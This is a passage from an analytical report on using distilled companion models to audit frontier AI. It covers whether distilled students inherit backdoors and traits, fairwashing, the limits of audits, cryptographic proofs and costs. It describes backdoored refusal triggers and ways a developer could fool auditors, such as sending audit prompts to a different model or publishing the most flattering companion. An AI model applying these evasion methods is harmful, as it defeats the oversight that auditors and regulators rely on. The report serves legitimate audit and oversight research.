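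*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors mostly fail to pass to a student distilled on clean data, though it also presents backdoors designed to survive distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of distillation matters. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a certain combination of common words, then distilled them on ordinary instructions with no examples of the backdoor. Some students learned from text their teacher wrote, and others from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

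| Student | Size relative to teacher | Triggered requests refused, learning from text | Triggered requests refused, learning from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Same | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | About a third | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Same | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Half | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused 99% or more of the triggered requests, so even the best student inherited the backdoor incompletely. The smaller student in each family inherited less of it. This is discouraging for an analog with at most 5% of the original's parameters, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. The trigger in the table transferred best of the four the researchers tried.

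Other hidden properties passed more easily from teacher to student. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from two science tests, and average student scores rose by about 2 to 5 percentage points with every form of distillation, even when the students saw only number sequences. Part of the rise did not come from training the teacher on the test questions. On the harder test, the smaller Qwen student gained 3.5 points from the trained teacher's numbers, but it also gained 2.0 points from the numbers of a teacher that had not been trained on the questions.

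A student can also end up with a backdoor that differs from its teacher's. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing the letters "tq". They then distilled students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They tried six other two-letter strings to see how specific the backdoor was.

One set of Gemma teachers, trained with the trigger at random places in the request, refused 99.9% of requests with the trigger and 14% of those with another string. Their students refused 79% and 26%, so the backdoor had become weaker and less specific. With the trigger at the end of the request, Llama teachers refused 100% of requests with the trigger and 71% of those with another string, while their students refused 97% and 6%. An auditor who mapped the backdoor in the Llama students would have learned little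 about which other strings made their teachers refuse.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the planted refusals. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-request backdoor from these 150 examples almost as well as they did with a teacher. Finding a backdoor in a companion therefore does not prove that the backdoor came from the deployed model. The researchers recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

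### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, as in the cat experiment with number sequences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. If they do, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects. A scaled-down companion has fewer weights than its original, so it can't start with the same ones.

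Tang and colleagues tested whether the effect needs that common origin. They gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on the sequences. Each student had a control trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points.

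The effect also occurs between models of different sizes and even architectures, but it is much weaker. Between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, only 18% of students beat every control, and their median rise was 1.9 points. Training on the teacher's probabilities worked more consistently, passing on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Companions need transfer from large models to small ones, but the 160-million-parameter model acquired little from any Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, although it passed its own preference to all of them.

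Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

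Nief and colleagues found that the trait could also depend on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% before training. An auditor who left out the prompt used in distillation could easily overlook such a trait.

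A student can learn a trait only if the trait changes the outputs it trains on. A memorized test or a fondness for an animal can shift the teacher's outputs slightly on many inputs, whereas a backdoor changes little until its trigger appears. Full probabilities reveal more of these small shifts than sampled text does, and a student with the same starting weights can learn them more easily. A distilled companion will therefore be least reliable about conditional and suppressed behaviour, which is much of what an auditor wants to find. To judge what a companion might have missed, the auditor would need to know its starting weights, the inputs used for distillation, and whether it learned from text or probabilities.

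### When a search of the companion finds nothing

Suppose researchers search a companion for circuits that produce deception and find none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that the deployed model has not thereby passed the test, because the companion may work differently inside. The researchers have shown only that they did not find such a circuit in the companion.

This result is still some evidence about the deployed model, and a little probability theory indicates how much. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the deployed model has a deception circuit. If it does, let c be the probability that the companion has one too, and s the probability that the search would then find it. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after an empty search is

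p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

If p is 10%, c is 50% and s is 60%, searching the companion and finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 7%. Finding nothing in the deployed model itself with equally good tools (c = 1) would lower it to about 4%.

These values are illustrative, since nobody knows c or s for deception in a frontier model. The experiments with refusal backdoors suggest that c could be anywhere from almost zero to quite high, depending on how the developer made the companion. Evidence on s is limited to the fact that current interpretability methods leave many behaviours unexplained even in the model under study. A trial with planted faults, like the one suggested for setting a fidelity standard, could estimate the product cs, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

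Regulators may read too much into a search that finds nothing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn of a similar mistake with tools that translate a model's activations into English. They argue that a regulator who believes these tools reveal a model's true thoughts could treat the absence of a worrying explanation as exoneration.

### Using the companion for leads

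Relying on a companion is easier to justify when it supplies a hypothesis that someone then tests on the deployed model. Šekrst and Geld describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A replacement model's graph suggested that Haiku first identified the state as Texas and then produced "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature in Haiku itself and put in one for California. Haiku answered "Sacramento", as the hypothesis predicted.

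The researchers changed features taken from the replacement model but observed the effect on Haiku's own answer, so a badly wrong graph would probably have predicted an effect that didn't appear. Šekrst and Geld note that this test reduces the dependence on the replacement model but doesn't remove it, because the researchers could only change features that the replacement model had supplied. They compare replacement models to model organisms in biology, where a result in mice is a reason to run a study in humans but can't substitute for one.

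A companion may lack a mechanism that the deployed model has, and this error can persist because nothing prompts anyone to test for the mechanism. If studying the companion instead leads researchers to expect a mechanism that the deployed model lacks, a test on the deployed model can expose the error, with only some work wasted.

Unlike the Texas hypothesis, some leads need no special access to follow up. If a companion behaves badly whenever a request mentions a particular subject, any customer can test the deployed model with such requests.

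### Bridges, interventions and certificates

Advocates of companions can reply that better training, such as bridged training, attempts to make the two models more alike inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a related technique called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a model on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and records how the answer changes. Making matching swaps in both models shows whether their corresponding parts do the same job. Developers could use the technique as a test or build it into the companion's training.

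In the network that compared two pairs of inputs, a swap in the second layer would have exposed the missing step immediately. But researchers can test only a limited number of swaps and inputs. A companion trained to pass these tests on ordinary text could still differ from the original when the input contains an unusual trigger.

Another reply is to certify the companion mathematically. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this for models in which a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Their certificate is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated through the altered model:

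original's loss ≤ altered model's measured loss + average gap between the two losses + allowance for unseen features + allowance for sampling error

The allowance for unseen features covers inputs that need autoencoder features missing from an earlier sample of text. The certificate counts as informative if its total is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all possible tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the total would stay above 16.97 bits even with unlimited test data. At layer 30, the best layer tested, the total was 7.9 bits, while the original model's measured loss was 5.3 bits.

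That is a clear pass, yet at layer 30 the altered model and the original ranked the same next token as most likely only 67% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate concerns predictions, not causes or meanings. It also covers only text like the sample they tested, 32-token passages from English web pages.

The certificate would also miss behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests. With the settings used, the two models' losses can differ by at most about 17 bits on any passage, so a complete failure on one passage in 10,000 adds no more than 0.0017 bits to the average gap, compared with a measured gap of 0.92 bits at layer 30. Ruling out rare failures would require a limit on the worst disagreement rather than the average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes work on a limit to how far two models' internal computations can differ when one closely reconstructs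 the other, which it lists among the field's open problems.

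## Companions made to look better than the original

A companion built in good faith can still miss a fault in the deployed model. A developer could also deliberately build or choose a companion that misses the fault, because a bad audit result could delay a product or bring a fine. The developer controls both the companion and the deployed model that auditors would compare it with.

Companies have already tried to manage what auditors find. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Meta's Ad Library, which regulators and researchers use to search for fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, run the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer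 scam advertisements as a result, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying advertisements systematically.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting an explanation or a surrogate that makes a model look fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, played the part of a dishonest company to see how easily it could be done. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and treated it as the deployed model. They then looked for a readable surrogate that agreed with the forest about most people but treated two groups more equally. They measured unfairness as a gap:

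unfairness = |share of group 1 who get the favourable answer − share of group 2 who get it|

Each surrogate was a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a reader applies in order. Their program, LaundryML, searched for rule lists that made this sum small:

(1 − β) × (share of people on whom list and forest disagree) + β × unfairness + λ × (number of rules)

A higher β puts more weight on fairness and less on fidelity, and λ keeps the list short. The program produced 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings of β and λ. The researchers picked the most faithful of the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest.

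When predicting from US census data who earns more than $50,000 a year, the forest had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the forest 90.8% of the time. An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second for the forest and last for the rule list. When predicting from Florida criminal records who would reoffend, the original model had a gap of 0.17 between racial groups and the rule list had a gap of 0.080. The two agreed only 74.8% of the time, which might make a careful auditor suspicious.

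A fidelity check would not reliably catch such surrogates, though. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise on four datasets with several kinds of model. Surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness still matched more than 81% of its decisions on the Florida records and at least 90% on the other three datasets. Surrogates of the same type that were not built to look fairer scored only slightly higher, so a threshold strict enough to reject the misleading ones would also reject many of the others. The misleading surrogates also did about as well on people whose data had not been used to build them.

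### How few decisions have to change

Suppose a lender's deployed model decides 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups, and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves 50 people in group B whom the deployed model rejected. Group B's approval rate rises to 50%, which halves the gap, and the surrogate still agrees with the deployed model on 95% of applications. If it instead approves 100 of the rejected people in group B, the gap disappears and agreement is 90%.

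Each changed decision moves the gap by one divided by the size of that person's group. The cheapest method is to change decisions in the smaller group, so

share of all decisions to change = (reduction in the gap) × (smaller group's share of all cases)

If groups A and B are the same size, a surrogate can close a gap of 20 percentage points between them by changing 10% of all decisions (0.2 × 0.5). If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, changing 2% is enough, so a surrogate with 98% fidelity could hide the whole gap.

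The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can infer from a companion. If the groups are equal in size, fidelity is 95% and the companion's gap is 10 points, the deployed model's gap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

An auditor who has the deployed model's genuine decisions can skip this inference and measure the gap directly. Fairwashing is therefore a danger mainly when the developer can falsify those decisions, or when the fault doesn't show in ordinary outputs. Auditors would most want a companion model to help find such hidden faults, but they would have no direct measurement to check it against.

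### The bouncer problem

A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give them some other reason, such as their white shoes. A person turned away can confirm that they are wearing white shoes, but can't tell whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears them.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved in *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) that a customer of a remote model is in the same position. The provider makes its decision with a discriminatory model. It then invents a second model, for that one request, that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer, and it explains the second model to the customer. Such a model always exists, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden features give the required answer. In their 2019 experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues set out to justify the rejections of women in the census data. For every one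 of these women, they found rule lists that agreed with the rejection and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

A tester can expose the lie by finding two people with identical permitted features but different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard this would be, using neural networks that rated 1,000 German bank customers as good or bad credit risks. Swapping one customer's age, employment, sex and status, and foreigner status for another's changed the decision 4.25% of the time. Swapping only sex and status changed it 0.27% of the time. By their calculation, a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that no discrimination exists, though their average rates imply fewer, about 110 and 1,700. A provider could make testing harder by limiting how many queries a customer sends, or by blocking anyone who sends hundreds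 of nearly identical applications.

A published companion has an advantage over explanations of single decisions because the developer must offer everyone the same fixed model and can't invent a new reason for each person. If the companion rejects one person for wearing white shoes, anyone can check whether it also rejects others who wear them. To deceive people, the developer must find a single false model that fits most of the decisions, as LaundryML does.

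### Developers that adapt after the audit

A developer can also answer every audit query truthfully and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how much an audit can guarantee in that case. It uses a framework from earlier work on manipulation-proof auditing, in which the developer tells the auditor what type of model it uses. The auditor sends queries and records the answers. The developer may then switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to those queries, since a changed answer would expose the switch.

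The auditor wants to know how far the gap between two groups could move after the switch. For a model type flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the distance between the lowest and highest possible gap is

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

The gap can run from −1 to 1, so a result of 2 means the audit has ruled out nothing. Auditing a tenth of each group reduces the result only to 1.8. No strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling, because in such a flexible model the answer about one applicant doesn't constrain the answer about another.

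An audit constrains simpler models more than flexible ones. A linear model weighs each feature the same way for everyone, so its answers about some applicants restrict its answers about others. In experiments that audited 10% of each dataset, linear models trained on census data left almost no room for manipulation, while the most flexible tree-based models left nearly the full range. The effect was much weaker on the Florida records, where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well.

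These are worst cases. A random sample still gives a sound estimate of how the model behaved during the audit, and an honest developer will not exploit the freedom the audit leaves. The theorem shows only that past answers cannot stop a developer with a flexible model from changing it.

### How much applies to language models

Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers that give yes-or-no answers about rows in a table. The proofs about adaptation assume a finite list of possible inputs and an auditor who knows everyone's protected trait. An approval gap has no direct equivalent in free text, so the numbers do not apply to chatbots.

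The reasoning about averages carries over to language models, because a fidelity score allows some disagreement between the companion and the original, and a dishonest developer can concentrate it on the inputs that would embarrass the developer. The freedom to adapt the model probably carries over too, because language models are extremely flexible and an auditor can test only a tiny share of possible prompts. Retraining a language model to behave differently on a few prompts may disturb its other behaviour, but the developer can avoid retraining by sending those prompts to another model.

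LaundryML's method would be harder to apply to language models, because they can't be listed one by one the way short sets of rules can. More simply, a developer could remove embarrassing exchanges from the text used for distillation, or train twenty companions from different random starting weights and publish the one that does best on safety tests. All twenty would be genuine products of distillation, so a description of the training method would reveal nothing wrong.

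### Comparing the models on secret queries

Auditors can run the same inputs through the companion and the deployed model without telling the developer which inputs matter. A developer that knows the inputs can cheat by changing very few answers. For example, with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, it can hide a gap of 0.01 between the groups by changing two answers.

Auditors can plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. Suppose the developer changes m of n answers and fails to recognise any given canary with probability q. The chance that k canaries expose it is

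1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

If q is 0.8, even 50 canaries have only an 18% chance of exposing two changed answers in 400.

Godinot and colleagues designed their 2026 protocol to make a dishonest developer change more answers. The auditor and developer first agree on a large pool of inputs, and the developer records and locks in its answers to all of them. The auditor then reads a random sample of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. Because the developer doesn't know which answers are in the sample, it has to falsify answers throughout the pool to hide unfairness. The table gives the calculated results for a developer that wants to hide half of its unfairness from an auditor with 50 canaries.

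| Data and protected trait | Answers changed, known sample | Answers changed, hidden sample | Chance of detection, known sample | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal records, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Florida criminal records, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

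The improvement depends on how cautious the developer is. The pool is twice the size of the sample, and the calculation assumes that the developer removes the whole gap across the pool to be safe, although it needs to hide only half. A developer willing to accept roughly even odds of failing the audit could change half as many answers. A canary would then be no more likely to expose it than with a known sample. In the Twitter data, the smaller group makes up only 8% of the pool, so very few changes are enough and the auditor would probably miss them either way.

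The developer also knows the pool, so good answers there may not reflect how the model treats customers. Auditors can pose as customers, but their queries have to look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to the model it claims to serve. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider could randomly mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect.

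Both papers are about checking whether an API serves a particular model, and the rank-based test compares the API's answers with those of a reference copy. Even a companion built in good faith would fail a strict test of this kind, because it is a different model from the deployed one. Secret queries can show how often the two models agree on a set of inputs, but not whether their internal workings are similar.

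### Fixing which model is meant

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that a developer computes from a file, such as a model's weights, and publishes. It reveals nothing about the file, and the developer cannot later produce a different file that matches it. If the developer publishes commitments for both the deployed model and the companion on the day of release, it cannot replace either one during a dispute and claim that nothing has changed, because an auditor who gets access to the weights can check them against the published strings.

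The commitment does not prove that customers receive answers from the committed model. A developer could commit to a well-behaved model, make an excellent companion for it, and serve customers a different model. To rule this out, auditors need either access to the computers that run the service or a proof attached to the answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to explanations. A bank commits to its model's weights. With each decision, it gives the customer an explanation and a proof that the committed model produced the decision and that the explanation was computed from that model by an agreed method. The method is a version of LIME that uses inputs close to the customer's. The bank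 and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of those inputs, so the bank can't pick a flattering set.

For small neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof shows that the bank followed the procedure with the weights it had committed to. But LIME's simple formula can miss the real reason for a decision, so a customer could receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof.

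Proofs for language models concern answers rather than explanations, and they have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds for each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than that system, partly because of faster hardware, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes another system, FlashProve, that can prove the output of a 400-billion-parameter model. The proof takes about 72 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

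FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whose answers can differ from the deployed version's, so the proof is itself about a stand-in. Song's own system checks random samples of the calculation as it actually ran. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing the answer took 5.5 seconds and producing a proof took about 570. Song suggests proving no more than 1% of responses. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, also check only a small fraction of requests and report that this slows the service by less than 1%.

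Sampling leaves some room to cheat. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass, which could be enough to change a one-word verdict after a long chain of reasoning. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song also describes an attack that uses "hollow" weights, where a nominally large model contains so many zeros, or such regular patterns, that it does little real computation. A proof that an answer came from the committed weights would still be valid.

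These proofs would be most useful when combined with secret queries. Auditors could demand a proof for each of their few hundred queries, and the developer could attach proofs to a random sample of customers' answers. If all the proofs matched the same commitment, the developer would find it much harder to use one model for auditors and another for customers. Auditors could then compare the companion with answers they trust.

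None of this proves that the companion resembles the deployed model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes a little closer by proving that committed weights reach a stated score on a public set of texts. A similar proof might establish a companion's fidelity score without revealing the deployed model, though the developer could tune the companion to the test texts if they were public.

### Supervising the companion's training

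A regulator could control how the developer makes a companion instead of testing the finished one. An inspector could watch the training, or the developer could supply a cryptographic proof of it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for one kind of tree-based model. The proof shows that the developer holds a particular dataset and that the stated training method produces the model it has committed to from that dataset, without revealing the data or the model.

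Requiring developers to prove how they trained a companion would stop them from using one method and describing another, but it would not ensure that the dataset was fair. A developer could leave out every prompt on which the deployed model misbehaves, distil a companion from the rest, and truthfully prove that it followed the rules.

A supervisor would have to choose some of the prompts and confirm that the recorded answers came from the deployed model. The supervisor should also fix the number of training runs and their random starting weights in advance, so that the developer can't train many companions and publish the most flattering one. Even then, a properly made companion can fail to inherit a backdoor or a suppressed ability from the deployed model.

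### Penalties for false statements

Penalties are the one remedy that needs no new technology. They deter a developer that weighs costs and benefits if

(chance of detection) × (penalty) > gain from cheating

In the best case in the table above, the chance of detection is 90%, so a fine slightly larger than the gain would be enough. In the worst case, the chance is 2.8%, and the fine would have to be about 36 times the gain. Penalties therefore work best alongside checks that have a good chance of catching false statements.

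The developer must also have made a claim specific enough to be false, such as a fidelity score for a named version. It would be hard to punish a developer for saying only that a companion is "representative" of the deployed model.

It is hard to prove that a developer meant to mislead, because companions made in good faith also differ from their originals, and a dishonest developer can blame the differences on the limits of distillation. A law could avoid that dispute by penalizing developers who report false scores, whatever their motive. It could also require developers to keep their training records and the companions they rejected, which might show how they chose the one they published.

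Regulators have some experience with companies that fail to provide required data. In 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, a case that Godinot and colleagues list among such failures. It is easier to prove that a company withheld data than that it supplied a misleading model.

### Silent updates

A companion that was accurate at release can become misleading without any dishonesty, because developers revise their models, the models' instructions and the software that runs them, often under the same product name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this problem from substitution, in which a provider swaps one model for another. An endpoint, the address to which customers send requests, can change its behaviour while the provider still considers the model the same.

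Such changes can be hard to notice from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the endpoints offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Testers could detect this because they had those weights, which outsiders do not have for a closed model. In 2020, Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a study of political polarization.

Repeating the fidelity test might not reveal an update either. Aïvodji and colleagues found in 2021 that surrogates built to make one model look better often matched other models for the same task about as closely. A companion could therefore score the same after an update that changed how the deployed model treats some group of people.

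The analog proposal makes the problem worse by letting laboratories publish a companion up to three months after deployment. If a laboratory took the full three months and updated its model every two months, each companion would describe a version that customers had stopped using a month earlier.

A rule could require a new, dated commitment for every change to the deployed system. In Song's design, the commitment covers the hidden prompts, number formats and method of choosing tokens as well as the weights, so a new system prompt would produce a new string. Proofs attached to customers' answers would then stop matching the old string, which would expose an undeclared update. But correcting a typing error changes the string just as completely as retraining the model, so someone would still have to test whether the update had made the companion obsolete. Until then, auditors could rely on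 the companion only for the version the developer had tied it to.

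## What a companion costs and who pays

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog model would cost $92,759 to make and publish, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. The real cost is probably millions of dollars, because their estimate leaves out the cost of training the analog on all of the original's data. The largest developers could still afford that easily. A weight-sparse companion of similar ability could cost more than the deployed model.

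### The estimate line by line

The estimate is for an analog with 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of the cost is for renting GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, at Amazon's on-demand price of $12.29 an hour.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the analog from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distil the frontier model into it | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
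| Store the weights for three years, with 20 terabytes of downloads | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

The hourly price is high for a company that rents GPUs in bulk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs of AI, assumes $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for the widely used H100 chip. At those prices, 7,400 hours would cost about $15,000.

The number of hours, however, is far too low. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a model is

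compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If both models train on the same tokens, a dense analog with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters needs about 0.5% to 5% of its compute. The paper's figure of 0.1% implies a frontier budget of about $100 million, so the analog should cost $0.5 million to $5 million in training alone.

The GPU-hours lead to a similar conclusion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers get 15% to 35% of a GPU's theoretical speed during this kind of training. At those rates, 5,700 hours on an H100-class chip would train an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 60 to 150 billion tokens. If the frontier model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, training the analog on all of them would take between 580,000 and 1.35 million GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million to $2.7 million even at $2 an hour.

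Upadhyay and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that cost should rise in proportion to model size when the data stay the same, but reply that the analog can share infrastructure with the frontier run, such as data annotation and training pipelines. Sharing would save money on collecting data and writing software, but their estimate includes neither expense, so the savings can't explain the low number of GPU-hours. The developer could instead train the analog on a small sample of the data, but that would break the proposal's rule about identical data.

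Distillation may also take more compute than the estimate allows, because the developer has to run the large model to get the outputs that the analog learns from. Running a dense model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. If the original is 100 times the size of the analog, producing the original's probabilities for a token takes about 33 times as much compute as training the analog on them. Reusing answers that the deployed model has already given to customers would avoid this, but the developer would need permission to use them, and saved text contains less information than full probabilities.

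An analog can also need a much larger share of the original's training compute if the original uses only some of its parameters for each token, because the rule of thumb counts only the parameters in use. The largest Qwen3 model in Vitenko's experiments has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token. A dense analog with 5% of the total would use all of its nearly 12 billion parameters for each token, so it would need more than half of the original's training compute. An analog with the same kind of architecture would avoid this problem, which is a practical reason for the proposal to require closely matched architectures.

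### Compared with current training budgets

Training a frontier model now costs much more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though the estimate relies on vague public statements by the company. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of Grok 4's parameters would cost about $2.5 million to $24.5 million to train, or 26 to 264 times the published estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data for the years since then, which put the most expensive run up to July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023.

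These sums are still small for the companies involved. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A $24.5 million analog would have added about 0.25% to that quarter's bill.

The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs that produced released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Making analogs at 5% of the cost of those final runs would have raised OpenAI's research compute spending by 0.5%.

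A developer might need a few trial runs to get an analog right, but it would already know which methods had worked for the larger model. Developers also run experiments at various scales before a final run, so some of the small models they need may already partly exist. The published estimate is therefore badly wrong about the amount of compute, but right that a frontier developer can afford the compute for a dense analog.

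### The price of sparsity

The sparse models described earlier are much more expensive. Gao and colleagues report that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Applying that penalty to whole frontier models gives the following training costs. In the middle row, the low end combines the cheapest analog with the lowest penalty, and the high end combines the most expensive analog with the highest penalty.

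| Companion | Original cost $100 million | Original cost $490 million (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense analog, 0.5% to 5% of the parameters | $0.5 million to $5 million | $2.5 million to $24.5 million |
| Sparse model as capable as the analog | $50 million to $5 billion | $245 million to $24.5 billion |
| Sparse model as capable as the original | $10 billion to $100 billion | $49 billion to $490 billion |

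OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A sparse twin of Grok 4 would cost at least that much, even at the lowest penalty. This cost estimate is a long extrapolation, since the measured penalty comes from small models trained on Python code, and nobody knows whether it would grow or shrink in larger models.

Part of the penalty comes from the hardware. An H100 has special units that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second. The rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered through its matrices, so almost all of the special units' multiplications are by zero. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the slower units could in principle finish about 60 times faster by skipping the zeros, although fetching scattered numbers from memory reduces the gain.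 Gao and colleagues found the slower units more efficient once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Skipping zeros helps less in training. The standard method selects which weights to keep at each step by calculating how every weight should change, including those currently at zero, and that calculation is dense. Training also starts with a dense network. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the penalty considerably, though not remove it.

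The suggested bridged sparse model for a narrow domain, such as deception, could bring the cost down to a level a developer might accept. If a dense model that cost $10,000 to train could handle the domain, a sparse one of equal ability would cost $1 million to $10 million. That estimate excludes training the bridges, which uses hybrid passes that cross into the deployed model at each block in turn. A 100-layer model has 200 blocks, and the average crossing leaves half of the model still to run, so each training text would require the equivalent of about 100 complete runs of the deployed model. The developer could avoid most of this computation by sampling a few crossing points for each text, but the two models might then match less closely.

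### What dictionaries and transcoders require

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders avoid the sparse-training penalty because the model they describe stays dense. Their size depends mainly on two matrices, one that reads activations into features and one that writes features back:

parameters ≈ 2 × (activations read) × (features)

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. For a model with 3,584 activations per token at each layer, like the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a dictionary for one layer would have about 115 million parameters at the smallest size and 7.2 billion at the largest, almost as many as the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, one dictionary for each of 40 layers would take up about 9 gigabytes at the smallest size and 570 at the largest.

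Training such a set takes little computation. By the same rule of thumb, training 40 of the largest dictionaries on one billion tokens of text would take about 1,400 GPU-hours at 35% of theoretical speed, or roughly $3,000 at $2 an hour. Storing the training activations is harder, since a billion tokens at 40 layers would fill about 290 terabytes. A developer can recompute them instead, but that takes more GPU time. Real projects also train many versions on more text, so their totals can be far higher.

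Cross-layer transcoders grow faster with depth because each feature can write to every later layer. A 40-layer model would need 820 writing matrices instead of 40. That may be one reason Google published them for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### Testing, documentation and reading

Upadhyay and colleagues double their estimate to 0.2% of a frontier budget to cover staff. This is generous as a proportion, since Epoch AI's comparison of three AI companies found that compute made up 54% to 62% of their costs and staff less than 25%. But much of the work doesn't shrink with the model. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the extra $92,759 would pay for one person for about ten weeks.

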